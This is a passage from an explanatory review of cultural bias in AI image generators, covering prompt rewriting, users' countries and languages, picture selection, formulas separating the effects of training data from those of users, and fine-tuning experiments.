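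The case study also leaves the original markedness ranking unresolved, because it measured pictures from open generators instead of the commercial systems' text. Researchers could easily check the ranking directly by sending English prompts about all 31 places to the same rewriters and seeing whether Finland still scores so much higher than the United States. How a prompt's language affects the generator itself is a separate question about what users contribute.

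### An American default more than a WEIRD one

The rewriters flattened Switzerland and Finland the most, though both are among the most WEIRD countries. A simple contrast between WEIRD countries and the rest therefore doesn't fit the flattening results. It fits the markedness scores better, since the Middle East and North Africa scored high, but Finland scored at least as high.

The label "English-speaking" fits some of the results. The United States and Britain were the two least marked places, although their prompts were also in the baseline's language. But Australia, like Switzerland and Finland, had a few distinctive words in nearly every rewrite, and Britain's pictures became much more stereotyped in the experiment. Germany, which is not English-speaking, was the third least marked place and one of the least flattened.

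"American" fits best because the United States was the least marked place in every system and among the least flattened, and in the experiment its pictures showed no distinctive cultural signs without rewriting. This agrees with the picture ratings and similarity tests described earlier, in which naming the United States changed the default pictures very little. But the comparison included only one country from sub-Saharan Africa (Cameroon), one from Latin America (Mexico) and none from Southeast Asia, so countries outside the audit could be even more flattened than Switzerland.

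### Can rewriting reduce bias instead?

The same technique can make pictures more diverse if its instructions ask for that. In *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators*, Peinl (2025) had language models modify prompts for Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux. The pictures became more varied and moved closer to population statistics, especially with the less advanced generators. However, the results sometimes departed from what the user wanted when prompts were elaborate, and the method had limits in representing disability.

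Peinl's results are compatible with the audit's because they concern different kinds of prompts. Peinl measured bias in pictures from neutral prompts, where a rewriter can vary the people and settings. The audit found stereotypes when the prompt named a place, and the rewriter had to supply details that make a picture look Finnish or Egyptian.

*Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images? (2025)* reports the same difficulty. Rewriting prompts with a language model and a set of criteria based on social theory reduced stereotypes in pictures from DALL·E, Midjourney and Stability AI's generators. For prompts about places and cultures, though, reducing stereotypes was in tension with keeping the pictures culturally specific. A rewriter that removed every local detail would bring Finland's markedness close to zero, but a picture of a Finnish lawyer would then look like the default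 lawyer, who is probably American.

Turning off the separate rewriting step would also leave some hidden instructions in place. Some newer generators use a language model to encode the prompt, and developers give that model a system prompt, a fixed instruction that accompanies every request. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) found that such generators followed prompts better than older designs but showed more demographic bias. Removing the system prompt weakened the gender associations in the encoded text. The evidence concerns demographic groups, not countries, but it means a developer's instructions can influence a picture even when the user's prompt is not rewritten.

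## What do users contribute?

The pictures people see also depend on who uses the generators, what users ask for, the language of their prompts, which pictures they keep and share, and how they judge the results. Researchers have tested the effect of prompt language in a large experiment. Most of the evidence on the other four factors comes from usage figures, prompt logs and surveys.

### Who uses image generators?

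If most users lived in WEIRD countries, the pictures in circulation could favor those countries even if the generators were neutral. Most users may have lived there in 2022, but the biggest markets are now much more varied. OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in India on April 21, 2026, and users there made more than a billion images with it in under a month (Rediff, *ChatGPT Image Generation Crosses 1 Billion Milestone In India*, 2026). OpenAI said that no other country came close in the first week (India TV, *India becomes biggest market for ChatGPT Images 2.0*, 2026). India also has the most weekly users of ChatGPT as a whole (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users*, 2026).

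Google's users are varied too. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, studied 2.1 million conversations from the first quarter of 2026 in which people made or edited pictures with Google's Nano Banana generators. The United States, India and Brazil were among the leading countries, and English, Spanish, Arabic and Portuguese among the leading languages. By May 2026, people had made more than 50 billion images with these generators, or well over 100 million a day, so the estimate of 34 million a day for all generators is out of date.

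In the 13-country survey by van Liemt and colleagues, 48% of respondents in India and 48% in Nigeria were "quite familiar" with generative AI, compared with 24% in the United States, 17% in France and 9% in Japan. The survey was online, and every Nigerian respondent was under 35, so these figures describe young internet users better than whole populations.

Users may also differ from other people in their country. In India, people aged 18 to 24 send the largest share of ChatGPT messages, according to OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT*. The usage figures don't include users' education or wealth, but if Indian users are richer and better educated than most Indians, a user base with many nationalities could still be fairly uniform in these two of the five WEIRD traits.

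Users affect the choice of reference distribution. A company could once have defended American-looking defaults by arguing that they matched its users. That defense is much weaker for a product whose largest market is India.

### What do they ask for?

*DiffusionDB* (Wang, Montoya and colleagues, 2022) contains 1.8 million unique prompts that users posted on Stable Diffusion's public chat server. Short prompts were the most common, but many people added phrases such as "highly detailed" or "greg rutkowski", the name of a Polish fantasy artist. Real prompts can therefore be quite different from the ones researchers use, such as "a kitchen". An artist's name can produce a European fantasy setting even when the user names no place.

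The second collection comes from CivitAI, a website where people share open generators and the pictures they make with them. *Civiverse* (De Rosa Palmini, Wagner and Cetinic, 2024) analyzed 6.1 million prompts from October 2023 to April 2024. Users mostly described people, particularly women, and often anime characters. The nationalities they specified were usually Asian, especially "Japanese" or "Korean". Much of the demand was for sexual content, and by April 2024 the site classed 73% of its new images as unsuitable for a PG-13 audience.

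These requests could fill a website with pictures of East Asian women regardless of the generator's defaults. The pictures would not skew Western, but they would not reflect how Japanese or Korean people see themselves either.

The nationality finding is approximate. The researchers split prompts at commas and kept only phrases that appeared at least 500 times, so they would have missed rarer nationalities and many places named within longer phrases. The two collections also don't represent users in general. *Patterns of Creativity* (2024) reports about 35 topics in DiffusionDB and 70 in a Civiverse sample of the same size, and attributes such differences to the sites' users and content rules. Civiverse also has only 52,905 contributors, according to *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), or about one for every 124 images.

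The Nano Banana study covers a much broader group of users. Tucker-Ray and colleagues had a language model classify each conversation by what the user explicitly asked for, then listed the ten countries where each kind of request was most common. The table shows the top three countries for five kinds of request.

| The user asks to | Countries with the highest shares of conversations |
|---|---|
| Include people | India (65.5%), Iraq (65.3%), Somalia (65.0%) |
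| Change clothing | Bangladesh (35.2%), Morocco (29.3%), Egypt (28.4%) |
| Change lighting | Somalia (28.4%), Malaysia (28.3%), India (28.1%) |
| Imitate an artist, public figure or character | Chile (5.2%), Argentina (5.0%), United States (4.9%) |
| Add absurdity or humor | Argentina (2.6%), Japan (2.5%), Poland (2.5%) |

If Bangladeshi users' pictures show more elaborate clothes than American users' do, the difference could come from what each group requested. Many people also start from their own photograph, which leaves less of the picture to generate. For example, the kitchen a generator draws by default matters less to someone who uploads a photo of their own kitchen and asks for new cabinets.

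The study gives no figures for countries outside each top ten, so it can't show how large most of these national differences are. To protect privacy, the researchers added random noise to the results and never read the prompts, so they couldn't check the language model's classifications by hand. They also selected the social-media requests by looking for trends they already knew from the press, blogs and social media.

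Tucker-Ray and colleagues also ranked the artists whom users named most often. Rembrandt came first, followed by Salvador Dalí and Francisco Goya. Of the top 25, 23 were from Europe or the United States, and the other two were Frida Kahlo of Mexico and Eduardo Kobra of Brazil. The list included no African or Asian artists, although the users came from all over the world.

This could mean that users everywhere ask for Western art, but the method may have favored Western artists. The researchers looked only for the 200 most-Googled artists, so they would have missed anyone else, however often users named them. "Rembrandt lighting" is also a standard term in portrait photography, which may have helped put Rembrandt at the top.

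Users also ask for styles from other non-Western countries. Rediff's list of popular prompts in India includes "Anime", "Chibi Sticker Pack" and "Manga Comic Strip", all based on Japanese popular art. The names sound like ready-made options in the app. If they are, OpenAI's choice of options also influenced the requests.

### How often do users name a place?

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often prompts name a place or culture, though such a count would show how much defaults matter. If few users who want a wedding picture specify the kind of wedding, the default will determine most of the pictures. Habits may also differ by country. An Indian user who has learned that "wedding" produces a white gown may start typing "Indian wedding", while an American has no reason to add anything.

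Without such a count, researchers can't assume that prompts resemble the captions in training data. *A Prompt Log Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation Systems* (2023) found that users' prompts differ considerably from the captions in open datasets. A short prompt like "a kitchen" may plausibly resemble captions that don't name a place, as argued earlier, but many real prompts also specify a style, a mood or a camera lens.

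There also seems to be no experiment in which people from different countries write their own prompts for the same task. Workshops by Kiden and colleagues come closest. Participants from 14 countries, including Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Lebanon and Switzerland, made pictures with Gemini by adding cultural details to a generic prompt. But they wrote the prompts together and started from templates, so the results can't show how each country's users would prompt on their own.

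A better experiment would ask people in several countries to write prompts for the same task, such as illustrating a wedding invitation. Researchers could run everyone's prompts through the same generator and compare the pictures with those from a fixed prompt. Any extra variation between countries would come from what people asked for.

### Does the language of the prompt change the picture?

Almost all prompts in the early logs were in English, including 98.3% of DiffusionDB's unique prompts, according to Wang and colleagues, and about 97% of Civiverse's prompts. Stable Diffusion learned mainly from English captions, so some people may have used English because it worked better. An English prompt is therefore weak evidence that its writer lives in an English-speaking country.

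Early experiments found that a prompt's language or script can change a picture even when the meaning stays the same. Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026), in *SoS*, describe two studies from 2024. Ventura and colleagues translated parts of prompts about cultural concepts into ten languages and found that the pictures could change greatly, often in line with stereotypes about the language's speakers. Struppek and colleagues replaced one letter with a look-alike from another script, such as a Cyrillic "о" for a Latin "o". This change alone could add imagery from the culture associated with that script.

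In January 2026, Holtermann and colleagues published a much larger test. They combined 171 cultural identities with the words "person", "woman" and "man" in three sentence patterns, which gave 1,539 English prompts. Native speakers checked and corrected translations into 13 other languages. Seven open generators each made one picture per prompt in each language, or about 150,000 in total.

Most of the prompts put language and content in conflict. A Finnish prompt might ask for a photo of a German person, for example. To measure which had more influence, the researchers turned each picture into an embedding and calculated

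score = cos(picture, culture average) − cos(picture, language average)

where cos is cosine similarity. The culture average is the mean embedding of all pictures for the named culture, in every language. The language average is the mean embedding of all pictures from prompts in that language, for every culture.

Suppose the picture from the Finnish prompt has a similarity of .70 to the average for Germans and .78 to the average for Finnish prompts. Its score is −.08, which means that the language had more influence than the request. A positive score means that the picture is closer to what the user asked for. These are the results for four of the generators:

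| Generator | Languages it was built for | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| AltDiffusion | Most of the 14 | .050 |
| Kandinsky 3 | English and Russian | −.007 |
| Kandinsky 2.1 | English and Russian | −.043 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Mainly English | −.048 |

The other three, Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, were also built mainly for English and had negative averages. FLUX.1's pictures followed the language most strongly for Korean, Finnish, Japanese and Chinese prompts. AltDiffusion usually drew the requested culture, but its pictures followed the language for Hindi, Amharic and Finnish, which it was not trained on. This suggests that more multilingual training helps, but it can't be the only factor, because the two Kandinsky generators cover the same languages and have very different scores.

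The paper's main result is that every generator except AltDiffusion had a "strong" tendency to follow the language in at least two of the 14 languages, and some in as many as six. But Holtermann and colleagues call a tendency strong if the median score is in the lowest quarter of all combinations of generator and language, so about a quarter of the combinations would count as strong even if language had little effect. The result shows that the problem extends beyond one or two generators, but it doesn't measure how serious the problem is.

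### Cultural cue or failure to understand?

A negative score can mean that the generator uses the prompt's language as a cue for where to set the picture, or that it cannot interpret the prompt and produces similar images for everything in that language. A vision-language model's descriptions of the pictures include examples of both.

Some image generators seem to have associated the language of a prompt with a place. Prompts in Finnish often produced snowy forests, and one version of Stable Diffusion drew trees in more than 68% of its pictures for Finnish. For prompts in Amharic, an Ethiopian language, over 20% of Stable Diffusion 3's pictures showed features such as arid or sandy land. In FLUX.1's pictures for prompts in Chinese, researchers found 61.9% of the visual stereotypes on an existing list about Chinese people.

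With Kandinsky 3, by contrast, the descriptions for Hindi, Japanese, Amharic and several other languages often included words such as "butterflies" and "dreamlike". These words have no particular connection to Ethiopia or India, so the generator probably failed to interpret the prompts. About a quarter of Kandinsky 2.1's pictures for Chinese prompts included blood, which could upset users whatever the cause.

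Holtermann and colleagues also looked for where in the text encoder the effect arises. An encoder processes a prompt in a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. They took the prompt's encoding from every fourth layer and used it to generate images with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Kandinsky 3. For most languages, scores were only slightly negative for the early layers and lower for later ones. In Kandinsky 3, scores for European languages moved back toward zero from layer 20 onward, while those for most Asian languages fell further.

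The researchers conclude that an encoder with too little exposure to a language relies on that language's surface form, and that later layers strengthen this tendency. The overall decline is weak evidence, because pictures from early layers often look like abstract noise. Such a picture resembles both averages about equally, so its score will be near zero anyway. The split between European and Asian languages in Kandinsky 3 is better evidence, since it occurs in later layers, where the pictures should be recognizable.

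The score is reasonably reliable. For each of 450 pictures, three people chose the best-fitting culture from five options, including the named culture and one that matched the language. The score agreed with the majority 74.0% of the time, and 79.1% without the English prompts. The researchers also repeated the test with houses in seven languages, and the scores for houses correlated closely with those for people (.88).

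All seven generators are from 2024 or earlier, and current commercial ones may handle other languages much better. Some rewrite requests in English before drawing, as *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* found for DALL·E 3 and Imagen 4. The earlier comparison of an American and a Chinese generator, with English and Chinese prompts, had mixed results.

Every prompt named a culture, so the experiment doesn't measure what the generators produce by default. Someone who writes "a house" in Finnish may be pleased to get a Finnish one. Holtermann and colleagues accept that language can be a useful cue for some prompts, such as the president's house, but not for others, such as "a medieval knight".

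The language of a prompt is a poor cue to where people who write in English live. A user in India who types "a house" in English gives the generator no more information about India than a user in Ohio does. If many of India's users write in English, localizing defaults by language would leave out much of the largest market.

### Which pictures do people keep and share?

Users can greatly change the mix of pictures by choosing which ones to keep. Suppose a generator makes four pictures per request, and each is equally likely to show a white gown or a red sari. A user who keeps a gown whenever there is one will get a gown 94% of the time (1 − .5⁴). Users' choices can also counteract a skew. If only 20% of the pictures show a sari, a user who wants one will still find at least one in 59% of the sets of four (1 − .8⁴).

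To identify what users contribute, researchers need to know both what a generator offered and what the user kept. Asking Midjourney to upscale a picture, or make a larger version of it, is a reasonable sign that the user wants to keep it. *Human Learning by Model Feedback* (2023) uses these requests to study how people revise their prompts, and notes that DiffusionDB has no equivalent record of which pictures people liked. The study concerns the wording of prompts, not the users' cultures.

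Civiverse contains only pictures that people chose to post, so the ones they rejected are missing. Comparing it with DiffusionDB wouldn't isolate the effect of this selection, because the two datasets come from platforms with different users, rules and generators.

The Nano Banana study has some indirect evidence from conversations in which a user discarded a picture and reran almost the same prompt. This was most common in Cambodia (21.2% of conversations), Hong Kong (18.9%) and Singapore (18.0%). The rest of the top ten were the Philippines, Senegal, Malaysia, Indonesia, Laos, Sri Lanka and Somalia.

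None of these places is Western, as we would expect if the generators served non-Western users worse. The pattern is worth investigating, but it doesn't show that cultural mistakes caused the retries. People may also retry because they enjoy seeing more versions or are asking for harder things. Tucker-Ray and colleagues didn't look at the pictures and, as with the other requests, give no figures for countries outside the top ten.

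Oppenlaender (2024), in *The Cultivated Practices of Text-to-Image Generation*, points out that no prompt can specify every detail, so the generator has to fill in the rest. The user may then settle for a picture that is "good enough" or give up. People whose idea of a kitchen, for example, is furthest from the generator's default would have the most to correct, so they might settle or give up more often. If so, the pictures in circulation would be more skewed toward the default than the ones people set out to make. This would matter even more if shared pictures became training data for later generators.

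Researchers could measure selection by showing people in different countries the same four pictures and recording which one each person keeps. Companies already have this kind of information from their users, but none of the usage studies described here reports it by country.

### What do people want from pictures of their culture?

Between September 2024 and January 2025, van Liemt and colleagues surveyed 5,629 people about what they expect from generative AI. One question was whether any aspects of their culture should never appear in its output. The table shows the results for nine countries, with one respondent's example from each.

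| Country | Yes | No | Not sure | Example of what should never appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 42% | 33% | 25% | Pyramids and Egyptian monuments |
| Italy | 41% | 32% | 28% | "Your own identity" |
| India | 39% | 39% | 21% | Stereotypes of the country |
| Japan | 35% | 30% | 35% | Relationships involving specific people |
| Nigeria | 34% | 45% | 22% | Prayers |
| United States | 32% | 35% | 33% | Spiritual and historical matters |
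| France | 29% | 37% | 34% | The church, religion and personal objects |
| Brazil | 28% | 40% | 32% | Samba or Carnival, shown commercially and out of context |
| Mexico | 23% | 41% | 36% | Traditions and language |

In every country, fewer than half of the respondents said that some parts of culture should be off limits, so the paper's description of a "significant global consensus" is too strong. The share who said yes was near the top in Italy and near the bottom in France, while Nigeria was close to the United States, so the answers don't divide Western countries from others.

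Respondents agreed more about which subjects need care. In every country except South Korea, "religion or tradition" was among the three identities that respondents most often considered important to their culture. Of those who chose it, 66% also considered it sensitive for AI to depict. In Germany, South Korea and the United States, respondents also mentioned painful historical events.

Inaccurate information was the most common concern among both people who knew generative AI well and those who did not. Van Liemt and colleagues report that respondents considered an inaccurate result more harmful than no result. This could justify refusing some requests, but a generator that avoided everything sensitive would leave out much of what people consider most important about their culture.

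The survey measured opinions about AI in general and didn't show anyone a generated picture, so respondents' reactions to a particular picture might differ from their answers. For example, someone who wants religion left out might not object to a respectful picture of a temple.

### Should the picture depend on where the user is?

Van Liemt and colleagues suggest "cultural configuration files" that would make a generator more or less likely to refuse a request depending on the user's region. A product could also adjust its defaults by region, so that the prompt "a kitchen" produced a Ghanaian kitchen for a user in Accra and a Canadian one for a user in Calgary. It could use a person's past requests to adjust these defaults too.

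Location would be an imperfect guide to what users want. A Nigerian student in Berlin might not want an image of a German kitchen, and the survey suggests that many people in Nigeria would name their ethnic group before their country. A regional setting would also apply the majority's limits to everyone in the region, including the 33% of respondents in the United Arab Emirates who said that nothing should be off limits.

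None of the studies described here tests how much current products adapt pictures to a user's location or history. Most used fixed prompts rather than ordinary people's accounts. If a product does personalize its pictures, it has no single default to measure, and a tester could see different pictures from those a regular user in Lagos sees.

### Do people from different regions judge the same picture differently?

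A picture may look accurate to one group and wrong to another, but the main rating studies weren't designed to measure this. *CulturalFrames*, CultDiff and the 2023 ratings study each asked people only about pictures meant to show their own country or surroundings, so the results can't show whether a German and a Nigerian would disagree about the same picture of a wedding.

To check their score, Holtermann and colleagues had three people from different countries judge the same pictures: a Chinese doctoral candidate, a German undergraduate and an Indian part-time worker, all men between 26 and 30. Their agreement was .55, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They agreed fairly well when a picture seemed to match the named culture or the language, but much less (.25 to .38) when it seemed to match neither.

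With only one rater per country, those differences could be personal rather than cultural. The German and Indian raters agreed with each other slightly more than either did with the Chinese rater, so there was no simple divide between Westerners and others. The raters also had to name a culture, which tests knowledge more than taste. The small Delft study described earlier found no regional difference in taste.

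People from the same country also disagree, as the raters in *CulturalFrames* did. To show a regional difference, researchers would need to ask dozens of people in each of several countries to judge the same pictures, then check whether judgments differed more between countries than within them.

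## Can the effect of the training data be separated from the effect of users?

Training data and users can both change how many Western pictures are in circulation, and researchers can't tell from the pictures alone which of them did. They can separate the two effects by changing one factor and keeping the other fixed. But they can't divide the skew toward Western pictures into fixed percentages, because the size of each factor's effect depends on the other factor.

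### The share of Western pictures as a sum

The number of Western pictures that a prompt adds to the total depends on three quantities:

- u(p) is the share of all requests that use the prompt p.
- r(q | p) is the probability that automatic revision turns p into the text q. Without revision, q is the same as p.
- m(q) is the probability that the generator draws a Western scene when it receives q.

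The overall share of Western pictures is

S = Σ u(p) × r(q | p) × m(q)

added up over every prompt and every revised version of it. Users determine u, and the company's rewriting software determines r. The last term, m, depends on the training pictures, but also on their captions, the text encoder and preference tuning. A change in m is therefore not always a change in the training data.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A generator without prompt revision draws a Western wedding for 80% of prompts that name no place and for 10% of prompts that name a non-Western place. At the start, 90% of prompts name no place. The table shows what happens if developers reduce the 80% to 50%, if half of users start naming a non-Western place, and if both happen.

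| Situation | Calculation | Western weddings |
|---|---|---|
| Start | .9 × 80% + .1 × 10% | 73% |
| Only the generator changes | .9 × 50% + .1 × 10% | 46% |
| Only the users change | .5 × 80% + .5 × 10% | 45% |
| Both change | .5 × 50% + .5 × 10% | 30% |

The second and third situations have different causes but almost the same result. Prompt revision could have a similar effect. If software added a non-Western place to a third of the prompts that didn't specify a place, the share would fall from 73% to 52%.

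When both the generator and the users change, the share falls by 43 points, and how much of the fall is attributed to each depends on which change is counted first. If the generator changes first, it accounts for 27 points and the users for the remaining 16. If the users change first, they account for 28 points and the generator for 15. Neither order is more correct. The effects overlap because the default matters less once more prompts name a place. A common convention is to average the two orders, which gives the generator 21 points and the users 22, but the average doesn't establish how much of the fall each one caused.

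Selection comes last. If people are k times as likely to keep a Western picture as any other, the share among the pictures they keep is

kept share = kS / (kS + 1 − S)

With k = 2, the original 73% becomes 84%. The 30% that remained after both improvements becomes 46%, so users' choices could cancel much of the progress.

Nobody can yet do this calculation with real numbers, partly because there is still no count of how often prompts name a place.

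### What happens when researchers replay old prompts

One experiment separated how much of an improvement in accuracy came from the generator and how much came from its users, although it didn't study culture. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, analyzed results from 1,893 people who each tried to reproduce a target picture in at least ten prompts. They randomly gave each person DALL·E 2, DALL·E 3 with its usual prompt revision, or DALL·E 3 with an instruction that suppressed most of the revision. Participants didn't know which version they had. Software measured how closely their pictures resembled the target.

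People using DALL·E 3 with less automatic prompt revision came closer to the target image than people using DALL·E 2. When the researchers ran the DALL·E 2 group's prompts through DALL·E 3, they got 51% of this improvement, which they attributed to the generator. They attributed the other 49% to users changing how they wrote prompts after seeing what DALL·E 3 could do. Automatic prompt revision removed 58% of the improvement.

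The 51% figure comes from changing the generator first and the prompts second. Running the DALL·E 3 group's prompts through DALL·E 2 would reverse that order and might give a different split.

The experiment also reveals a problem with the invented wedding example, which treated generators and users as independent. If people adapt their prompts to the generator, a better default could lead them to name places less often. Someone who had learned to type "Indian wedding" might go back to typing "wedding". In the example, if the default improved to 50% but everyone stopped naming a place, the share of Western weddings would be 50% instead of 46%. Ordinary users may adapt less than the participants, who had an exact target and could earn a bonus for matching it.

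### The bias amplification paradox

Training teaches a generator to match its data, so it is puzzling when the generated pictures look more skewed than the training pictures. Seshadri and colleagues call this the bias amplification paradox. They studied it with gender and occupations, and measured amplification as

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T is the percentage in the training pictures. For the engineers described earlier, this gives 40 − 25 = 15 points with all the training pictures, but zero with only the ones whose captions left gender out.

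The table shows the average across occupations for one version of Stable Diffusion as the comparison becomes fairer.

| Comparison | Apparent amplification, in points |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.6 |
| Only captions that leave gender out | 8.7 |
| Only captions worded like the prompts | 6.8 |
| Captions worded like the prompts that leave gender out | 4.4 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.7 |

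For the last row, the researchers gave the generator the training captions as prompts. Many of those captions stated the person's gender, and the generator nearly always followed them, so a close match was easy. For captions that didn't state gender, amplification was still only about 2 points.

In terms of the sum above, the generator's response to a given text was close to what the training pictures for that text would predict. Most of the apparent amplification came from the mix of texts, because researchers' short prompts are not a random sample of captions. The researchers acted as users here, and their wording affected how biased the generator seemed.

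Small differences in wording also changed the amount of amplification. After the adjustments in the fourth row, 1.1 points remained for prompts that began "A photo of the face of" and named an occupation, but 8.7 points remained when they began "A portrait photo of" instead. Stable Diffusion mostly drew men for a portrait photo of an attorney and mostly women for an attorney at work. An audit that uses only one phrase may therefore be a poor guide to what users see.

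The pictures are just as skewed whether or not we call the skew amplification. Seshadri and colleagues couldn't isolate the effect of the text encoder because its training data are not public.

### How well do data statistics predict the pictures?

Girrbach and colleagues' audit of LAION-400M, described earlier, found that the training pictures predicted about 64% of the variation in Stable Diffusion's gender balance. For CLIP's gender associations, the figure was 57% to 71%, depending on which pictures they used for the test. Fitting curves instead of straight lines added only one to three percentage points.

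The 64% is the share of the variation that the data predict, not the share of the bias that they cause. If a generator always drew exactly half as many women as its training pictures showed, the data would predict 100% of the variation, even though every set of generated pictures would underrepresent women relative to the data.

The remaining 36% can't be attributed to users either, because the study had none. Every prompt had the form "A picture of a sailor". The remainder could include indirect links between words, training methods and chance variation in the generated pictures. It could also reflect differences between datasets, because the versions of Stable Diffusion in the study were trained on parts of a larger LAION collection, not on LAION-400M.

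These two studies are therefore strong evidence that training data influence gender in generated pictures, but neither measures how much of the bias would disappear with different data.

### What carries over from gender to culture?

The warning about captions applies here too. Suppose 30% of all wedding pictures in a training set are non-Western, but most of their captions name a place, so only 10% of the pictures captioned simply "wedding" are non-Western. If the generator draws non-Western weddings 10% of the time for the prompt "wedding", it has matched the pictures whose captions resemble the prompt, even though a comparison with all the wedding pictures would suggest it had cut the non-Western share by two-thirds.

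The numbers for gender bias don't apply to cultural bias. Software can label the gender of people in many pictures, but finding out where a picture comes from is much harder. Gender balance also has an obvious reference point of 50%, while the right mix of cultures is open to dispute.

Although their test for race was inconclusive, Girrbach and colleagues did find some evidence about ethnicity in the training pictures. They used software to describe each person and looked for topics unusually common for each group. For White people, these included aging, pregnancy and flowers. For South Asian people, they included Indian religions, Bollywood and kabaddi, a team sport. This fits the suspicion that pictures of ordinary life show White people by default, while other groups appear with cultural signs. But the researchers had used words connected with countries and cultures to find examples for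 training their race-labeling software, so the software may have learned to rely on some of those signs.

Captions containing crime-related words also appeared with images of people labeled Middle Eastern about three times as often as expected. A generator could learn this association, but the audit didn't show that any generator had.

### Fine-tuning on pictures from one culture

A correlation can't show what a generator would draw if it had learned from other pictures. Researchers can test this only by changing one factor and keeping the others fixed. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* did this for the wording of prompts. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished generator further on a smaller collection, is a relatively cheap way to do it for the data.

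In *SCoFT*, Liu, Schaldenbrand and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 150 to 200 pictures for each of five countries: China, South Korea, India, Mexico and Nigeria. For each country, at least five people who had lived there for five years or more supplied the pictures and captions. The pictures covered traditional and modern subjects, including food, clothing, buildings and festivals.

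Such a small collection creates a risk that the generator will simply copy it. The researchers therefore added a penalty for memorizing the pictures, and a rule that compared each new picture with two others. One was a resident's picture, and the other was the original generator's attempt at a similar scene. In simplified form, the rule is

loss = max(0, d(new, resident's) − λ × d(new, original) + margin)

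where d measures how different two pictures look and λ sets how much the original generator's attempt counts. Training tries to reduce the loss, so it moves the new picture toward the resident's picture and away from the generator's old habits.

Fifty-one people from the five countries then ranked pictures from the original generator and three fine-tuned versions, with 1 as the best rank. The average rank for cultural representation improved from 3.07 for the original to 1.84 for the best version, and the average rank for avoiding stereotypes improved from 2.98 to 1.91.

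The new pictures account for only part of the improvement. All three fine-tuned versions were trained on the same collection, but the simplest one had an average rank of only 2.56 for cultural representation. The rest of the improvement came from the training method. The ranks compare only four versions, so they can't measure exactly how much each change contributed, but they do show that improving the data is a separate change from improving how it is used.

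Liu, Wang and colleagues ran a larger experiment, on Chinese culture only, in *On the Cultural Gap in Text-to-Image Generation*. They started with 143 million web pictures that had Chinese captions and translated the captions into English. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 300,000 of these picture-caption pairs, chosen either at random or by software that looked for accurate translations and captions that mentioned the objects in the picture. Native Chinese speakers rated pictures generated from 500 prompts on Chinese themes, giving higher scores to better pictures.

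| Version | Culturally appropriate | Objects present | Visual appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.61 | 3.66 | 3.06 |
| Fine-tuned on random pairs | 4.22 | 4.27 | 3.65 |
| Fine-tuned on selected pairs | 4.71 | 4.74 | 3.92 |

Random pairs helped a lot, and the same number of pairs with better captions helped more. But with random pairs, visual appeal rose almost as much as cultural appropriateness, so some of the benefit may have come from extra training in general. The experiment didn't include a version fine-tuned on 300,000 pictures from elsewhere, which would have shown how much.

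Both experiments are good evidence that a generator can learn to draw a culture better from a fairly small collection. They are much weaker evidence about what it draws when a prompt names no culture. In the wedding example, the training would improve the pictures for people who already ask for a non-Western wedding, but the experiments don't establish what happens for people who type only "a wedding". *SCoFT* lists varied pictures for general prompts as a second goal, but describes its method as focused on prompts that name a specific culture. It includes some promisingly varied pictures for "a photo of a person", but doesn't measure how common such results are.

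### A default that survived fine-tuning

*Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) describes an open generator whose developers tested what it draws when a prompt names no country. They first trained it on 187 million pictures from public collections and later fine-tuned it on data that included a large, high-quality Chinese set. They then asked it in English and in Chinese for a street photograph of an elderly man collecting scrap, with a trash can and a traffic light. In both languages, the generator mostly drew Western faces and Western-looking streets.

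The developers conclude that a generator forms its cultural associations in the first phase of training and that fine-tuning "only scratches the surface". If they are right, neither Chinese-speaking users nor Chinese pictures added late in training can change the default much.

The developers' evidence is too limited to settle this. They show a few examples but give no rates, and they don't compare the generator before and after fine-tuning. If the Chinese pictures had reduced the share of Western streets from, say, 95% to 70%, the examples might look the same. The developers also acknowledge that the Western bias of the public collections is hard to measure, so their explanation is plausible but untested.

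Other results in *Boogu-Image-0.1* show that later training can teach a generator specific things. It learned to draw a previously unseen volunteer after about 4,500 exposures to photographs with captions in the language of the prompt, and to write unfamiliar Chinese characters after about 300 exposures to each. In both cases, though, the prompt identified what to draw, by the volunteer's name or by the character itself, whereas the street prompt didn't mention China.

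This difference could explain why the fine-tuning studies seem to disagree. Fine-tuning may add things that users can ask for by name but barely change the response to unspecific prompts. The captions could contribute to this, since training on pictures captioned "a street in Chengdu" may do little to change what the generator draws for "a street". Researchers could test this by fine-tuning on the same pictures with and without place names in the captions.

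Later training can also affect details that users don't specify. The Boogu developers warn that heavy tuning for attractiveness narrows a generator's output. When they asked two of ByteDance's Seedream generators for "A sixty-year-old Chinese woman", the images showed women with polished makeup and idealized features, which the developers attribute to such tuning. So even if their own fine-tuning had little effect on the default, other kinds of later training may have more.

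### Training the same generator on controlled doses

The most direct test would be to train the same generator from scratch several times, changing only the cultural mix of its training pictures. Nobody seems to have done this for culture. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) did it for unsafe pictures, such as violence and nudity, in *No Safe Dose*. They kept the design, settings and test prompts the same and varied the number and proportion of unsafe training pictures. Each generator made 10,000 pictures, which software checked for unsafe content.

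| Training pictures | Unsafe training pictures | Unsafe share of training | Unsafe share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9 million | 0 | 0% | 16.6% |
| 7.9 million | 96,000 | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 8.2 million | 412,000 | 5% | 25.5% |
| 8.6 million | 829,000 | 9.6% | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2% | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 26.2% |

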